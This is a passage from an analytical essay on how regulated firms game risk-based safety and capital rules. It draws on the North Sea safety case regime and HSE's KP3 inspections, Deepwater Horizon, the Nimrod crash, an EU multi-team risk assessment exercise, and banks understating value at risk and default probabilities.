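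At the end of 2010 the industry set itself a target of halving leaks within three years, from a baseline of 187 in 2009, an unusually bad year. By 2011 the total had fallen by a third from that baseline, but by only a fifth from the 2010 total of 157. This can happen without manipulation, because a bad year tends to prompt a new target and to be followed by a better year.

Deaths are an even weaker test. British waters had no comparable disaster between Piper Alpha and the beginning of 2011, and supporters of the regime took this as proof that it worked. British platforms had been producing since 1967, so the earlier rate was one disaster in 21 years. If the danger had not changed, the industry would still have had about a one in three chance of reaching 2011 without another. In March 2012, shortly after the lowest leak count in the series, a well on the Elgin platform blew out and released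 gas for about seven weeks. The gas did not ignite and everyone on board escaped.

Any improvement is also difficult to attribute to the regulations, because a disaster that killed 167 people would probably have changed behaviour under any kind of regulation, at least for a time. When researchers from Aberdeen University interviewed 21 companies for HSE's 1995 evaluation, nine said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems. Ten of the other twelve mainly credited Cullen's report.

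### KP3: inspectors test the equipment

Between 2004 and 2007 HSE examined whether the equipment described in accepted safety cases worked. Its Key Programme 3 (KP3) covered nearly 100 installations run by 33 companies, about 40 per cent of the platforms in British waters according to Offshore Technology. Two deaths from equipment failures in 2002 helped prompt the programme. Inspectors also visited many platforms where nothing had gone wrong, so KP3 is much better evidence of how often safety cases fail than any inquiry into a single disaster.

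According to HSE's *Analysis of inspection reports from Asset Integrity Key Programme 3*, each team had three inspectors, two of them technical specialists, who worked from standard templates. They marked each topic red for a major failing, amber for an isolated failure or incomplete system, and green for compliance. A central committee then reviewed the reports and gave each platform one colour per topic, which limited the influence of a lenient or severe team. The inspectors also recorded the results of tests on the equipment.

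The plant was in poor condition on more than half of the installations. The ventilation meant to seal the *temporary refuge*, where workers shelter from smoke and gas, failed to some degree in 64 per cent of tests, according to Steinzor. In *3-year study concludes industry needs stronger focus on asset integrity* (2008), Taf Powell, then head of HSE's Offshore Division, reported serious concern about the doors of these refuges and the deluge systems that spray water on fires, and noted that these had been key issues at the time of Piper Alpha. SHP's *Asset integrity remains a challenge for offshore industry* (2009) mentions maintenance backlogs of 26,000 hours. The main pipework and load-bearing structures, however, were in reasonable condition.

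All of these platforms operated under the safety case regime. Powell explains how their equipment could be so bad by pointing to the performance standards, many of which were generic and impossible to measure. One company used the same standard on all its installations even though their systems differed. A test can show whether a valve closes within 12 seconds (an invented figure), but an operator can hardly fail a standard that only requires the valve to close promptly. As a result, neither onshore managers nor anyone else could tell whether the equipment met its standards. KP3 does not show that operators wrote vague standards on purpose, and Powell blames low oil prices, cost cuts and a shortage of engineers for the decline in maintenance. But vague standards would also have suited an operator who wanted to conceal gaming.

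To guard against this, every operator must have an independent competent person check its safety-critical equipment, but the operator appoints that person, much as polluting plants in Gujarat once chose their own auditors. Lauder concedes that KP3 revealed shortcomings that had gone undetected despite what he calls robust regulation. When operators knew that equipment was faulty, they often relied on an "operational risk assessment", in which they argued that the crew's actions would make up for the fault. An American reactor owner similarly claims that its staff would have opened a closed valve by hand.

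Mobile drilling rigs did better than fixed platforms on nearly every topic, though not in the upkeep of safety-critical equipment. Powell suggests commercial reasons for this. A rig has a resale value, customers audit it before they hire it, and it earns nothing when it breaks down. He also observes that financial analysts constantly compare oil companies' costs, which pushes costs down, while nobody compares their risks in the same way. Many companies claimed in their safety cases to manage safety better than average, which cannot be true of most of them.

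KP3 showed that an accepted safety case was weak evidence that the fire doors would shut. It cannot show that safety cases were worse than the old rules, because HSE had never tested platforms so thoroughly under those rules. HSE threatened closures and prosecutions, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *UK's HSE criticizes North Sea energy structure*. In July 2008 the responsible minister ordered a review of progress, which HSE published a year later. HSE found good progress but said that more work was needed to sustain it. Oil & Gas UK told Energy Voice that companies had resolved all the "red light issues".

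The remedy included new numerical indicators. Powell thought that managers who distrusted their risk estimates could focus on a few clear indicators, such as overdue maintenance and equipment running in a degraded state. In 2009 the industry adopted three shared indicators: the leak counts (which dated back to 1996), the verifiers' findings, and the backlog of safety-critical maintenance. Companies could game at least the last of these by rescheduling work so that it is no longer overdue, but managers who have to report the backlog every quarter can hardly claim not to know about it.

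### Injury rates in the Gulf of Mexico

Powell also found that senior managers in the North Sea paid too much attention to data on everyday injuries and too little to the precursors of major accidents. Companies and regulators in the Gulf of Mexico made the same mistake, with far worse consequences.

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), the federal agency responsible for offshore safety, relied on detailed rules. Its inspectors used checklists and mostly examined hardware. Steinzor cites a Wall Street Journal count of 55 inspectors for more than 3,500 offshore facilities. The MMS also collected the government's income from offshore oil, so it had much the same conflict of interest as the British Department of Energy before Piper Alpha.

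On 20 April 2010 gas from BP's Macondo well reached the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and exploded. Eleven men died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. The National Commission that President Obama appointed to investigate found that the crew had misread a pressure test that indicated the cement at the bottom of the well was not holding. MMS rules neither required that test nor explained how to interpret it, so an inspector could have completed every required check on the rig that day without learning about the danger.

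Deepwater Horizon was a safe rig by the usual measure. It had gone seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work, and on the day of the blowout, managers from BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, were on board partly to congratulate the crew. Nine of those killed worked for Transocean. The following spring, the company told its shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety, judged by its rates of injuries and potentially severe incidents. Safety counted for a quarter of the executives' cash bonuses, and they received about two-thirds of the maximum for that part. After a public outcry, the top executives gave the money to a fund for the victims' families.

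Transocean did not need to falsify anything to reach this result. A rig with 120 people on board, each working twelve hours a day, accumulates about 526,000 working hours a year. At one recorded injury per 200,000 hours, it has between two and three injuries a year, mostly trapped fingers and falls. If the yearly chance of a blowout is 1 in 1,000 and a blowout would hurt 30 people, blowouts add 0.03 to the expected number of injuries, or about one per cent. If the crew neglects the well until a blowout is ten times as likely, there will still be no blowout in 99 years out of 100, and in those years the neglect will not change the recorded injury rate.

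A bonus based on the injury rate gives managers a reason to spend their time on gloves and handrails rather than on pressure tests of the cement, which bring them no reward. This is an example of Holmström and Milgrom's multitask problem.

BP had already been warned about this. After an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in March 2005, a panel led by James Baker, a former Secretary of State, investigated safety at BP's American refineries. The panel reported in January 2007 that BP had wrongly taken its improving injury rates as a sign that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions. The National Commission later reached a similar view of the offshore industry.

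Steinzor accepts that a worker's slip on an oily deck is little evidence of whether a company can prevent an explosion. But she argues that a company that neglects maintenance and ignores daily injuries is also more likely to have a catastrophe. She notes that reports on industrial disasters repeatedly find neglect by top management, though those reports cover only companies that had disasters. A high injury rate may well be a warning sign, but a low one, like Deepwater Horizon's, is weak evidence that a company can prevent a disaster.

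Andrew Hopkins's *Explaining "Safety Case"* reports that the Commission recommended that the United States adopt a risk-based approach to each facility, "similar to the 'safety case' approach in the North Sea". The government instead required operators to have a safety management programme, but did not make them submit it for acceptance before drilling. It is uncertain whether a safety case would have prevented the blowout. An operator that had to justify its plan to a sceptical assessor might have decided in advance which pressure reading would require it to stop. Judging by KP3, it might equally have promised only to conduct appropriate tests.

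BP is an awkward example for supporters of the British system. It had operated in the North Sea for decades, and Steinzor asks why it did not bring its safety habits to the Gulf. In the Aberdeen study, 15 of 16 operators had said that the regulations benefited their operations overseas.

### Norway's home-made limits

Norway combined the two approaches differently. Its regulations required oil companies to carry out quantified risk assessments and compare the results with risk acceptance criteria, but companies chose the criteria themselves for many risks. A company might, for instance, accept no more than 10 expected deaths per 100 million working hours.

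If an engineer estimates that a platform design will cause 9, the design passes. Another layout might bring the figure down to 5 for a little more money, but nobody has to consider it because the first already meets the criterion. Stopping just inside the limit is a familiar problem, but here the company also controls the limit and can choose one that its usual designs already satisfy.

Aven, Vinnem and Røed (2006), in *On the Use of Goals, Quantitative Criteria and Requirements in Safety Management*, started from the Norwegian industry and argued against managing safety by numerical criteria. They want managers to set goals, generate several alternatives and use risk analysis to compare them, rather than to certify one design. Aven and colleagues describe this as closer to the British ALARP principle, though not a direct application of it. They support the proposal with reasoning and examples,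 but the British experience suggests some caution. A critic can attack the figure when a company mechanically meets a poor criterion, but may find it harder to challenge a persuasive document that compares the company's favourite with two deliberately bad alternatives.

Norway's incident records probably suffer from some under-reporting. The safety authority regularly surveys offshore workers, and some have agreed with the statement that people often embellish reports of accidents and dangerous situations. These answers are opinions, so they cannot show how much goes unreported. Contractors also have a motive to keep injuries out of the records if oil companies consider injury rates when they award work.

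### Secrecy

Steinzor objects to the British system mainly because outsiders cannot check it. HSE, the company and its consultants see the whole safety case, but workers' representatives see it only in limited circumstances. Academics and campaigners therefore cannot tell whether HSE accepts weak arguments. American pollution permits, by contrast, are public. She also sees no British offshore equivalent of the Government Accountability Office, which exposed the NRC's decision on Davis-Besse.

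Defenders of confidentiality can reply that a company writing for the public would let its lawyers remove every admission of weakness, and that the assessor needs those admissions most. A full description of a platform's vulnerable points would also help a saboteur. The people most at risk do have some access, since operators must consult safety representatives and give them a summary. In HSE's 1995 survey of 1,102 offshore workers, 72 per cent said that the requirement for an accepted safety case made them more confident that somebody was managing the risks. But almost a quarter thought that a safety case was an instruction from HSE to the company, so their confidence is weak evidence.

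Steinzor's argument about secrecy is stronger than her argument that the British standards are lax. She bases the latter on their tolerating a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 and capping spending at £1 million for each life saved. But by her own account, the first figure is only the upper limit of the tolerable range, and HSE generally multiplies the second by six. The resulting £6 million is about $9.5 million at the exchange rate she uses, slightly more than the $8.8 million she cites for the US Environmental Protection Agency.

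Publishing documents does not guarantee that anyone will read them in time. BP's official response plan discussed the effects of a spill on walruses, which do not live in the Gulf, and listed a dead man among the experts to call. These errors were obvious to any reader, but they came to public notice only after the Gulf spill, when the Associated Press found them.

Operators could answer much of Steinzor's objection by publishing their performance standards and test results, even if they kept the rest of the safety case private. Outsiders could then see that a refuge door had failed its test without reading 500 pages of argument. HSE went part of the way in March 2008, when it released KP3 information on individual operators and installations after a freedom of information request (HSE, *Offshore Industry*, 2008). By 2012, Oil & Gas UK was also naming the operator responsible for each reported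 leak on its website.

### Comparing the Gulf with Europe

Steinzor also compares the safety records of the two regions, using figures that drilling companies voluntarily gave to their trade association. Nobody audited them. These are the totals for 2007 to 2009:

| | US waters | European waters |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 112.9 million | 106.0 million |
| Injuries with lost time | 108 | 171 |
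| Injuries with restricted work | 237 | 109 |
| All recordable injuries | 651 | 505 |
| Deaths | 5 | 1 |

Per hour worked, the Gulf had about 40 per cent fewer lost-time injuries than Europe, but a fifth more recordable injuries and nearly five times as many deaths. The difference between the lost-time and recordable comparisons may reflect how companies treat injured workers. A broken finger is recorded as lost time if the employer sends the worker home, but as restricted work if he stays on the rig with light duties. American companies may have assigned light duties more often to protect their lost-time rate, but differences in sick pay and medical practice could produce the same pattern.

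Deaths are harder to reclassify than injuries, but there were only six. If both regions had been equally dangerous, there would have been about a one-in-eight chance that at least five of the six deaths occurred in American waters. The National Commission used a larger set of figures, covering the whole offshore industry from 2004 to 2009, and also found a death rate more than four times higher in American waters than in European ones. Many of the same companies worked in both regions, so the difference is probably partly due to how governments regulated them.

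The comparison does not show that safety cases caused the difference. "European waters" include Norway's, where companies set their own criteria, as well as Britain's, and the regions also differ in their wells, weather and workforce. The choice of years matters at least as much. Including the eleven men who died on Deepwater Horizon would triple the American total, and starting the European count in 1988 would add the 167 deaths from Piper Alpha.

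## The Nimrod aircraft: a safety case that missed the fault it was meant to find

The Royal Air Force's Nimrod was a reconnaissance aircraft developed from the Comet airliner. The official checkers approved its safety case without reading it properly, whereas HSE's assessors read offshore safety cases before accepting them. On 2 September 2006, about eighteen months after the checkers finished, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, minutes after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died.

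The government had Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigate the wider causes. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

### Hot air beside fuel

The fire started in a bay next to a fuel tank. The bay should have stayed free of fuel, because ducts carrying hot air from the engines ran through it. Haddon-Cave thought that fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a duct, and that the next most likely source of the fuel was a leaking pipe coupling. The manufacturers had created the hazard in stages, fitting the first duct in about 1969, adding another in about 1979 and installing permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. In November 2004 a duct burst on another Nimrod, and Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

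Enemy forces near the crash site cut the examination short, and most of the wreckage later disappeared. The Board of Inquiry had to rely on photographs and recording equipment, though British and American accident investigators confirmed its main conclusions. BAE Systems, the successor to the manufacturers, said the cause "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. The main doubt is where the fuel came from. This matters little for judging the safety case, because it should have identified the danger of any fuel reaching a hot duct.

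### Who wrote, checked and accepted it

Regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. Work on the Nimrod's safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases, identifying and assessing the hazards. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, which managed support for the fleet, accepted that work and completed the third phase. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

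When BAE Systems handed over its work in 2004, it had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". The groups overlapped, so between 40 and 70 per cent of the hazards were unfinished. Many had only a vague recommendation for further work. Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot ducts, was both open and unclassified.

In August 2004 the project team graded the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable". Such grades combine severity with likelihood, and a fire that destroys the aircraft has the highest severity, so the grade depended on how unlikely the team thought it was. The duct on the other aircraft burst three months later, while the safety case was still unfinished, so the team had time to reconsider. According to a BBC report reposted on an aviation forum, the team's leader told the inquest that there had been a mistake in the hazard assessment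 and that, with later knowledge, they would not have passed the Nimrod as safe to fly.

Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption behind this work that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. But the refuelling equipment was only about fifteen years old, so half of that record was irrelevant to its safety. The other half was weak evidence, as a clean record usually is when accidents are rare. Ducts and couplings also wear, so an aircraft's history may understate the danger as it ages.

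### Gaming and incompetence

The clearest case of gaming was at the 2004 handover meetings. According to Haddon-Cave, BAE Systems gave the project team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had completed the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. This made the evidence look better to the ministry without changing the aircraft.

Most of the other failures were incompetence or neglect. BAE Systems planned the work badly, rushed it, and made errors of fact, analysis and grading. The project team gave the job to a relatively junior person without enough supervision, did not adequately involve the aircraft's operators and did not read BAE Systems' reports carefully. The team's grading was unrealistic, but Haddon-Cave calls the team sloppy and complacent and does not suggest that it knew H73 was intolerable.

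It is harder to say whether QinetiQ's approval was gaming. The company's staff signed off BAE Systems' work without reading any of the reports. Haddon-Cave calls this lax, not dishonest. But anyone who saw the approval would have assumed that an independent expert had examined the work, so the approval had the same effect as gaming.

Anybody who opened the reports could have counted the unfinished hazards, so the gaming at the handover depended on nobody looking. The "Tolerable" grade was much harder to challenge, because only a reader who knew the aircraft could see that it was wrong. A numerical rule that forbade approval while any hazard remained open would have stopped the handover in 2004. But such a rule also encourages people to close hazards quickly, which they can do by grading them generously, without any work on the aircraft.

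### Why nobody noticed

The ministry owned and flew the Nimrod, paid for its safety case and approved it, with no review by a regulator as independent as HSE's offshore assessors. Haddon-Cave said the ministry "outsourced its thinking". Its project team could rely on BAE Systems' knowledge of the design and on QinetiQ's independence, and each firm could expect someone else to catch its mistakes.

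The project team was also under pressure to save money. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of Haddon-Cave's review, describes a "strategic goal" of cutting the defence logistics organisation's output costs by 20 per cent in five years. A former senior officer told Haddon-Cave that people who wanted to get ahead had once needed to be on top of airworthiness, but by 2004 they needed to be on top of their budget. Officials dropped full airworthiness audits, abolished the post of chief engineer and removed a level of supervision above the project team's leader, who said he had felt "abandoned".

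This is Holmström and Milgrom's multitask problem, with a savings target in place of valve tests. Nobody measured the quality of the safety case, so managers lost nothing by neglecting it to concentrate on savings. Haddon-Cave thinks these pressures partly explain the leader's failures but don't excuse them.

In 1998 an airworthiness review team, relying on judgement rather than a target, warned the ministry of low staffing, declining experience and a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands on the fleet. Officials dismissed its concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Ten years later Haddon-Cave heard many of the same concerns from the rank and file at the Nimrods' base. Bevan and Hood had recommended visits to hospitals because staff talk to visitors, but the review team's superiors ignored what it had heard.

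### Risk cases

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "Risk Cases", because their purpose is to manage risk, not to assume safety. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* summarises his six principles: a risk case should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents. Home-grown meant that the ministry should write its own risk cases. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that the old regime had produced "paper safety" at the expense of real safety, and he criticised audits that examined only the process.

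Risktec quotes a simple definition of a risk case as reasonable confirmation that "risks are managed to ALARP levels", but this leaves room for disagreement. The coroner at the Nimrod inquest recommended grounding the fleet until the RAF had carried out certain repairs. Haddon-Cave rejected this, saying the coroner had misunderstood ALARP.

The ministry accepted the need for a separate regulator, and in December 2009 the Defence Secretary told the Commons that it would create a military aviation authority (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009). The new name for safety cases did not last, and the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* uses the old term. The authority found that military safety cases were still, all too often, collections of evidence that was not coherently connected to the claim. An independent regulator can at least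 find and publish such a weakness, which nobody did for the Nimrod before the fire.

### Does writing a safety case invite bias?

Haddon-Cave blamed the way people had used the safety case, but Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the method itself is at fault. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she limits the term to an argument for why a system is safe. Her main objection is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Even an honest person whose job is to show that an aircraft is safe will look for reassuring evidence, and may find plenty of it.

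The Nimrod fits this description well. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes Haddon-Cave's description of the work as "archaeological", meaning that its compilers dug up old design documents instead of analysing the aircraft afresh. He also found that nobody had analysed past duct failures or monitored trends in fuel leaks, though someone trying to prove that the Nimrod was dangerous would have started with those records.

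Leveson also argues that the bias spreads to the regulator, who adopts the outlook of the people presenting the evidence instead of opposing them. In a 2014 exchange on the System Safety mailing list, Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld asked why, if so, the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs are not badly affected by it. According to a message in a related thread, companies present the same evidence for the same equipment under both systems, and assessors seem to approach the two in the same way. Leveson replied that Ladkin was using an invented, unusually narrow definition of the bias.

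Ladkin's question is a good one, but the comparison rests on personal experience, and the two systems differ in other ways. According to the Military Aviation Authority, commercial aircraft fly in a stable and well-understood context, while the way the armed forces use an aircraft varies greatly. There is also much less evidence to contradict a biased assessment of a thirty-year-old reconnaissance aircraft than one of an airliner, which can be compared with many similar aircraft and flights.

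Other specialists concede part of Leveson's case. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins say that some criticisms rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they consider confirmation bias a credible risk. They add that people could ask the same hard questions about the value of any safety activity. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research showing that producing a safety case free of the bias is extremely difficult or even impossible. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that Leveson's criticisms closely echo Haddon-Cave's, but still defends safety cases that people use effectively.

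Confirmation bias can explain why the Nimrod's assessors believed it was safe, and perhaps why they graded H73 so leniently, but not why QinetiQ approved reports that nobody there had read. A format that required arguments against the aircraft would have helped with the bias, but someone at QinetiQ still needed to read the reports before approving them.

### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

Even honest and careful analysts can reach very different answers. In the ASSURANCE project, which the European Union funded from 1998 to 2001, seven teams assessed the same ammonia storage plant. They included HSE's major hazards unit, a consultancy, a university and several research institutes. All had the same documents, the same chance to visit the site and answers to the same questions. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues compared the results in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical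 Establishments* (2002).

Six teams calculated how often particular accidents would happen. These are their lowest and highest estimates for five of the eleven common scenarios, converted from yearly frequencies:

| Accident | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck unloading arm breaks or disconnects | once in 6.7 million years | once in 270 years | 25,000 |
| Ten-inch pipe breaks | once in 50 million years | once in 2,500 years | 20,000 |
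| Ship unloading arm breaks or disconnects | once in 240,000 years | once in 170 years | 1,400 |
| Pressurised tank bursts | once in 2 million years | once in 77,000 years | 26 |
| Four-inch pipe breaks | once in 17,000 years | once in 1,400 years | 12 |

If a regulator had set a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for the ship's unloading arm, the arm would have failed on four teams' estimates and passed on the other two.

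Much of the spread came from ordinary choices. For the ten-inch pipe, one team assumed 100 metres of pipe in use for 20 hours a year, while two others assumed at least 800 metres in constant use. At a typical failure rate of 1 in 10 million per metre per year, the first team's assumptions give one break in about 44 million years, while 800 metres in constant use gives one in 12,500 years. For the refrigerated tank, two teams used the same source but took figures that differed by a factor of fifty, because one treated it as a tank with a protective outer shell and the other as a full containment tank. Analysts also tend to underestimate this uncertainty. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which each team's stated margin of error was much narrower than the spread between teams.

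The teams agreed much more closely on how the accidents ranked by likelihood. All six ranked a burst truck tank among the least likely, and four ranked an accident with the ship's unloading arm as the most likely. This supports Aven and colleagues' argument that risk analysis works better for comparing alternatives than for certifying one design against a limit.

Instead of calculating frequencies, the seventh team counted how many independent failures would have to coincide to cause each accident. It ranked the accident involving the truck tank among the most likely and the one involving the ship's unloading arm among the least likely, nearly the reverse of the other teams' ranking. Lauridsen and colleagues object that counting barriers is not enough without judging how good each one is. One team's result cannot show that non-numerical methods are worse in general, but here avoiding frequencies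 did not prevent a very different answer.

None of the teams had a stake in the result. An analyst who works for the plant's owner could choose the lower figure at each step and cite a published source for every choice. The regulator can limit this by prescribing the data and requiring the owner to justify the length of pipe and hours of use, or by commissioning a second estimate from someone who has not seen the first.

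### Decisions made in advance

*Good practice and pitfalls in risk assessment*, a study by HSE's Health and Safety Laboratory that HSE published as research report RR151, examines how people misuse this freedom. It reviews criticisms of risk assessments in the literature and illustrates the problems HSE had encountered with 26 case studies. The pitfalls that JOIFF's *Incident Report* lists from it include carrying out an assessment to justify a decision already made, failing to identify all the hazards, using consultants ineffectively, leaving out employees with practical knowledge and doing nothing with the results. The Nimrod's safety case had at least three of these faults. It missed hazards, used consultants ineffectively and left out employees with practical knowledge.

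HSE selected the case studies as illustrations, so they show that these practices occur but not how often. An assessment written after the decision is hard to refute because competent teams can differ by a factor of a thousand, as the ASSURANCE results show, and the figure the owner needs is often one that some expert would defend. An inspector can more easily check the order of events. If a firm ordered the equipment in March and its risk assessment is dated June, the inspector can ask what the firm would have done if the assessment had come out differently.

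## Bank capital: numerical rules that run on the bank's own risk model

A bank's capital is, roughly, what it owns minus what it owes. If a bank has £100 billion of assets and owes £94 billion to depositors and other lenders, it can lose £6 billion before any of them loses money. Shareholders often prefer less capital, because the same profit then gives them a higher return, so regulators set a minimum. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a body of central banks and bank supervisors, negotiates the international standards, and each country writes them into its own law.

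The Committee's first standard, in 1988, sorted assets into a few broad categories with fixed *risk weights*. A loan to a company counted in full, most mortgages counted at half their value, and the bank needed capital equal to 8 per cent of the weighted total. Anyone could check the calculation, but a £100 million loan needed £8 million of capital whether the company was thriving or close to bankruptcy. From the late 1990s the Committee let banks use their own models for trading risks, and its second standard, Basel II, extended this to loans. Regulators set the formula, and the bank supplied its inputs. The seven teams that assessed the ammonia plant reached very different answers even though they had nothing to gain from any of them, whereas a bank saves money whenever its estimate comes out low.

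### Value at risk and the 250-day test

For its trading positions, a bank estimates its *value at risk* (VaR), the loss that it should exceed on only 1 per cent of days. Suppose the figure for one day is £10 million. The capital rule covers a ten-day period, and banks usually convert the figure by multiplying it by the square root of 10, which gives £31.6 million. The regulator then multiplies the result by at least 3, so the bank needs about £95 million of capital. (The actual rule mostly uses an average over sixty days.)

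Regulators check the model by comparing its loss estimates with actual losses. Under the Basel Committee's technical note *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), they count the days, out of about 250 trading days in the past year, on which the bank lost more than its VaR. These days are called *exceptions*. A correct model should produce 2.5 of them on average, but the number varies by chance. The Committee therefore calculated how often models of different quality would produce each number of exceptions.

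| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Chance if the model covers 99% of days | Chance if it covers only 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | green | 3.00 | 89.2% | 12.8% |
| 5 | yellow | 3.40 | 6.7% | 10.9% |
| 6 | yellow | 3.50 | 2.7% | 13.8% |
| 7 | yellow | 3.65 | 1.0% | 14.9% |
| 8 | yellow | 3.75 | 0.3% | 14.0% |
| 9 | yellow | 3.85 | 0.1% | 11.6% |
| 10 or more | red | 4.00 | under 0.1% | 22.1% |

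A correct model therefore leaves the green zone by bad luck in 10.8 per cent of years. A model that covers only 97 per cent of days still stays in the green zone in about one year in eight, although its VaR is about a fifth too low if profits and losses follow a normal distribution. No single cut-off would catch most bad models without also punishing many good ones, so the Basel Committee created the yellow zone, where supervisors use judgement. They should raise the multiplier unless the bank can show that its model is sound. In the red zone the increase is meant to be automatic. The Committee considered even a limited framework like this "preferable to a purely judgmental standard".

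The Committee has since replaced the 1996 note, but its current *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* still includes backtesting, now for individual trading desks as well. A bank has new trading results every day, so its regulator can test a risk estimate far sooner than a nuclear regulator can.

### What a bank gains by understating its risk

If the bank in the example reports a VaR of £8 million instead of £10 million, its capital requirement falls from £95 million to £76 million. If its results are normally distributed, it will lose more than £8 million on about 3.1 per cent of days, or about eight days a year. Eight exceptions raise the multiplier to 3.75, and the requirement returns to £95 million.

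The Committee chose increases in the multiplier that should bring a faulty model back to the 99 per cent standard, with some allowance for extreme losses. A bank that understated its risk therefore ends up with roughly the capital it should have had all along, but up to a year late. Supervisors will also question the bank, and in serious cases they can forbid it to use the model. But the higher multiplier is closer to a delayed capital requirement than to a fine, and a bank that is short of capital now may welcome the delay. If markets stay calm, the multiplier may never rise.

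Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, examined 497 quarterly reports from 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013 for signs that banks exploit this delay. Their test relies on the fact that a bank taking more risk should report a larger VaR, so its losses should still exceed the reported figure on one day in a hundred. Every bank should therefore have about 0.63 of these exceptions in a quarter of 63 trading days, however much risk it takes.

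The average was 0.54 overall, but it was 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 afterwards. Sudden market movements explain part of the jump, since they can cause exceptions even when a bank reports its risk honestly. To remove that effect, Begley and colleagues compared each bank with its own average and with other banks in the same quarter. A bank whose capital was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter had 1.17 more exceptions during that quarter. On their assumptions, such a bank was understating its VaR by about 20 per cent, the same as in the example.

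Begley and colleagues offer several reasons to doubt that the weaker banks simply had worse models, which the crisis exposed. The link between low capital and exceptions was stronger at banks with large trading businesses, which save more by under-reporting, and after a fall in the bank's share price, when raising new capital is expensive. It was strongest in the last quarter of 2008, just after Lehman Brothers collapsed, when the same fall in capital went with 4.35 more exceptions. When banks had little capital, the VaR they reported also rose less in response to past market volatility, which suggests that they chose convenient assumptions about volatility.

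Begley and colleagues also compared banks on either side of the boundary between the green and yellow zones. A bank with four to eight exceptions in the past three quarters could expect to end the year in the yellow zone anyway, so it had less to lose from another. Such banks averaged 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, against 0.28 for banks with three or fewer. This result is weaker than the one about capital, because only 24 observations were in the yellow group and a bank with many recent exceptions may just have a bad model. The researchers argue that model quality is unlikely to change abruptly at four exceptions, and they found a similar gap when they left out the banks furthest from the boundary.

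The sums at stake were moderate. In 2008 the capital charge for trading risk averaged 4.1 per cent of the banks' core capital, so hiding a fifth of the charge would have freed less than 1 per cent of the average bank's core capital. The charge was 13.3 per cent at the most exposed bank.

Banks can lower their VaR figure without breaking any rule, because they choose the simulation method, the holding period and the length of the historical data. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova collected data on these choices by hand and found that banks with little capital tended to make less conservative ones. An examiner who looked at one such bank would find only permitted choices. The pattern appears only when many banks are compared, which outsiders can do because regulators have given VaR a fixed definition.

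### Loans and the probability of default

For loans, the main input is the *probability of default*, the bank's estimate of the chance that a borrower will fail to pay within a year. The bank may also estimate how much the borrower would owe at default and how much of the loan the bank would lose. Under the internal ratings-based approach, a Basel formula converts these estimates into a risk weight.

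Suppose a bank makes a typical £100 million corporate loan and would lose 45 per cent of the money in a default. If the bank puts the probability of default at 1 per cent, the formula gives a risk weight of 92 per cent, so the bank needs about £7.4 million of capital. At 0.5 per cent, the weight is 70 per cent and the bank needs £5.6 million. The lower estimate cuts the capital requirement by nearly a quarter.

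Supervisors have much less evidence for testing this estimate than for testing VaR. A bank with 200 such loans expects one default a year if the probability is 0.5 per cent and two if it is 1 per cent. If the true probability is 1 per cent and defaults are independent, then in about 40 per cent of years the bank will still see one default or none. But defaults cluster in recessions, so several good years in a row are even weaker evidence.

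Germany's introduction of Basel II in 2007 let researchers test banks' own risk estimates. Banks could choose between their own models and a more traditional method, and those that chose models adopted them in stages. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, used the Bundesbank's records of individual loans to compare lending under the two methods. They concluded that banks had "optimized" the new rules to lower their capital requirements, and that banks understated risk more when they stood to gain more from it. Large banks benefited at the expense of smaller ones.

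In an earlier version of the paper, Behn and colleagues found that banks' estimated default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual rates. If a bank reports 1 per cent for the loan in the example and the true figure is 1.5 to 2 per cent, its capital is 13 to 20 per cent too low. Loans that banks made under the model-based method also had higher default and loss rates. Banks charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that their loan officers knew about risk missing from the regulatory estimates.

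Matthew Plosser and João Santos's *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018) studied loans in the United States that several banks had made jointly. Each bank reports its own probability of default for the same borrower, so differences between reports come from the banks. Banks with less capital reported lower risk. The pattern also held within each bank over time, and it was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans. Low-capital banks' estimates also explained loan interest rates less well, so they apparently contained less information. An earlier version of the paper put the gap in reported default probability across a whole portfolio at up to one percentage point.
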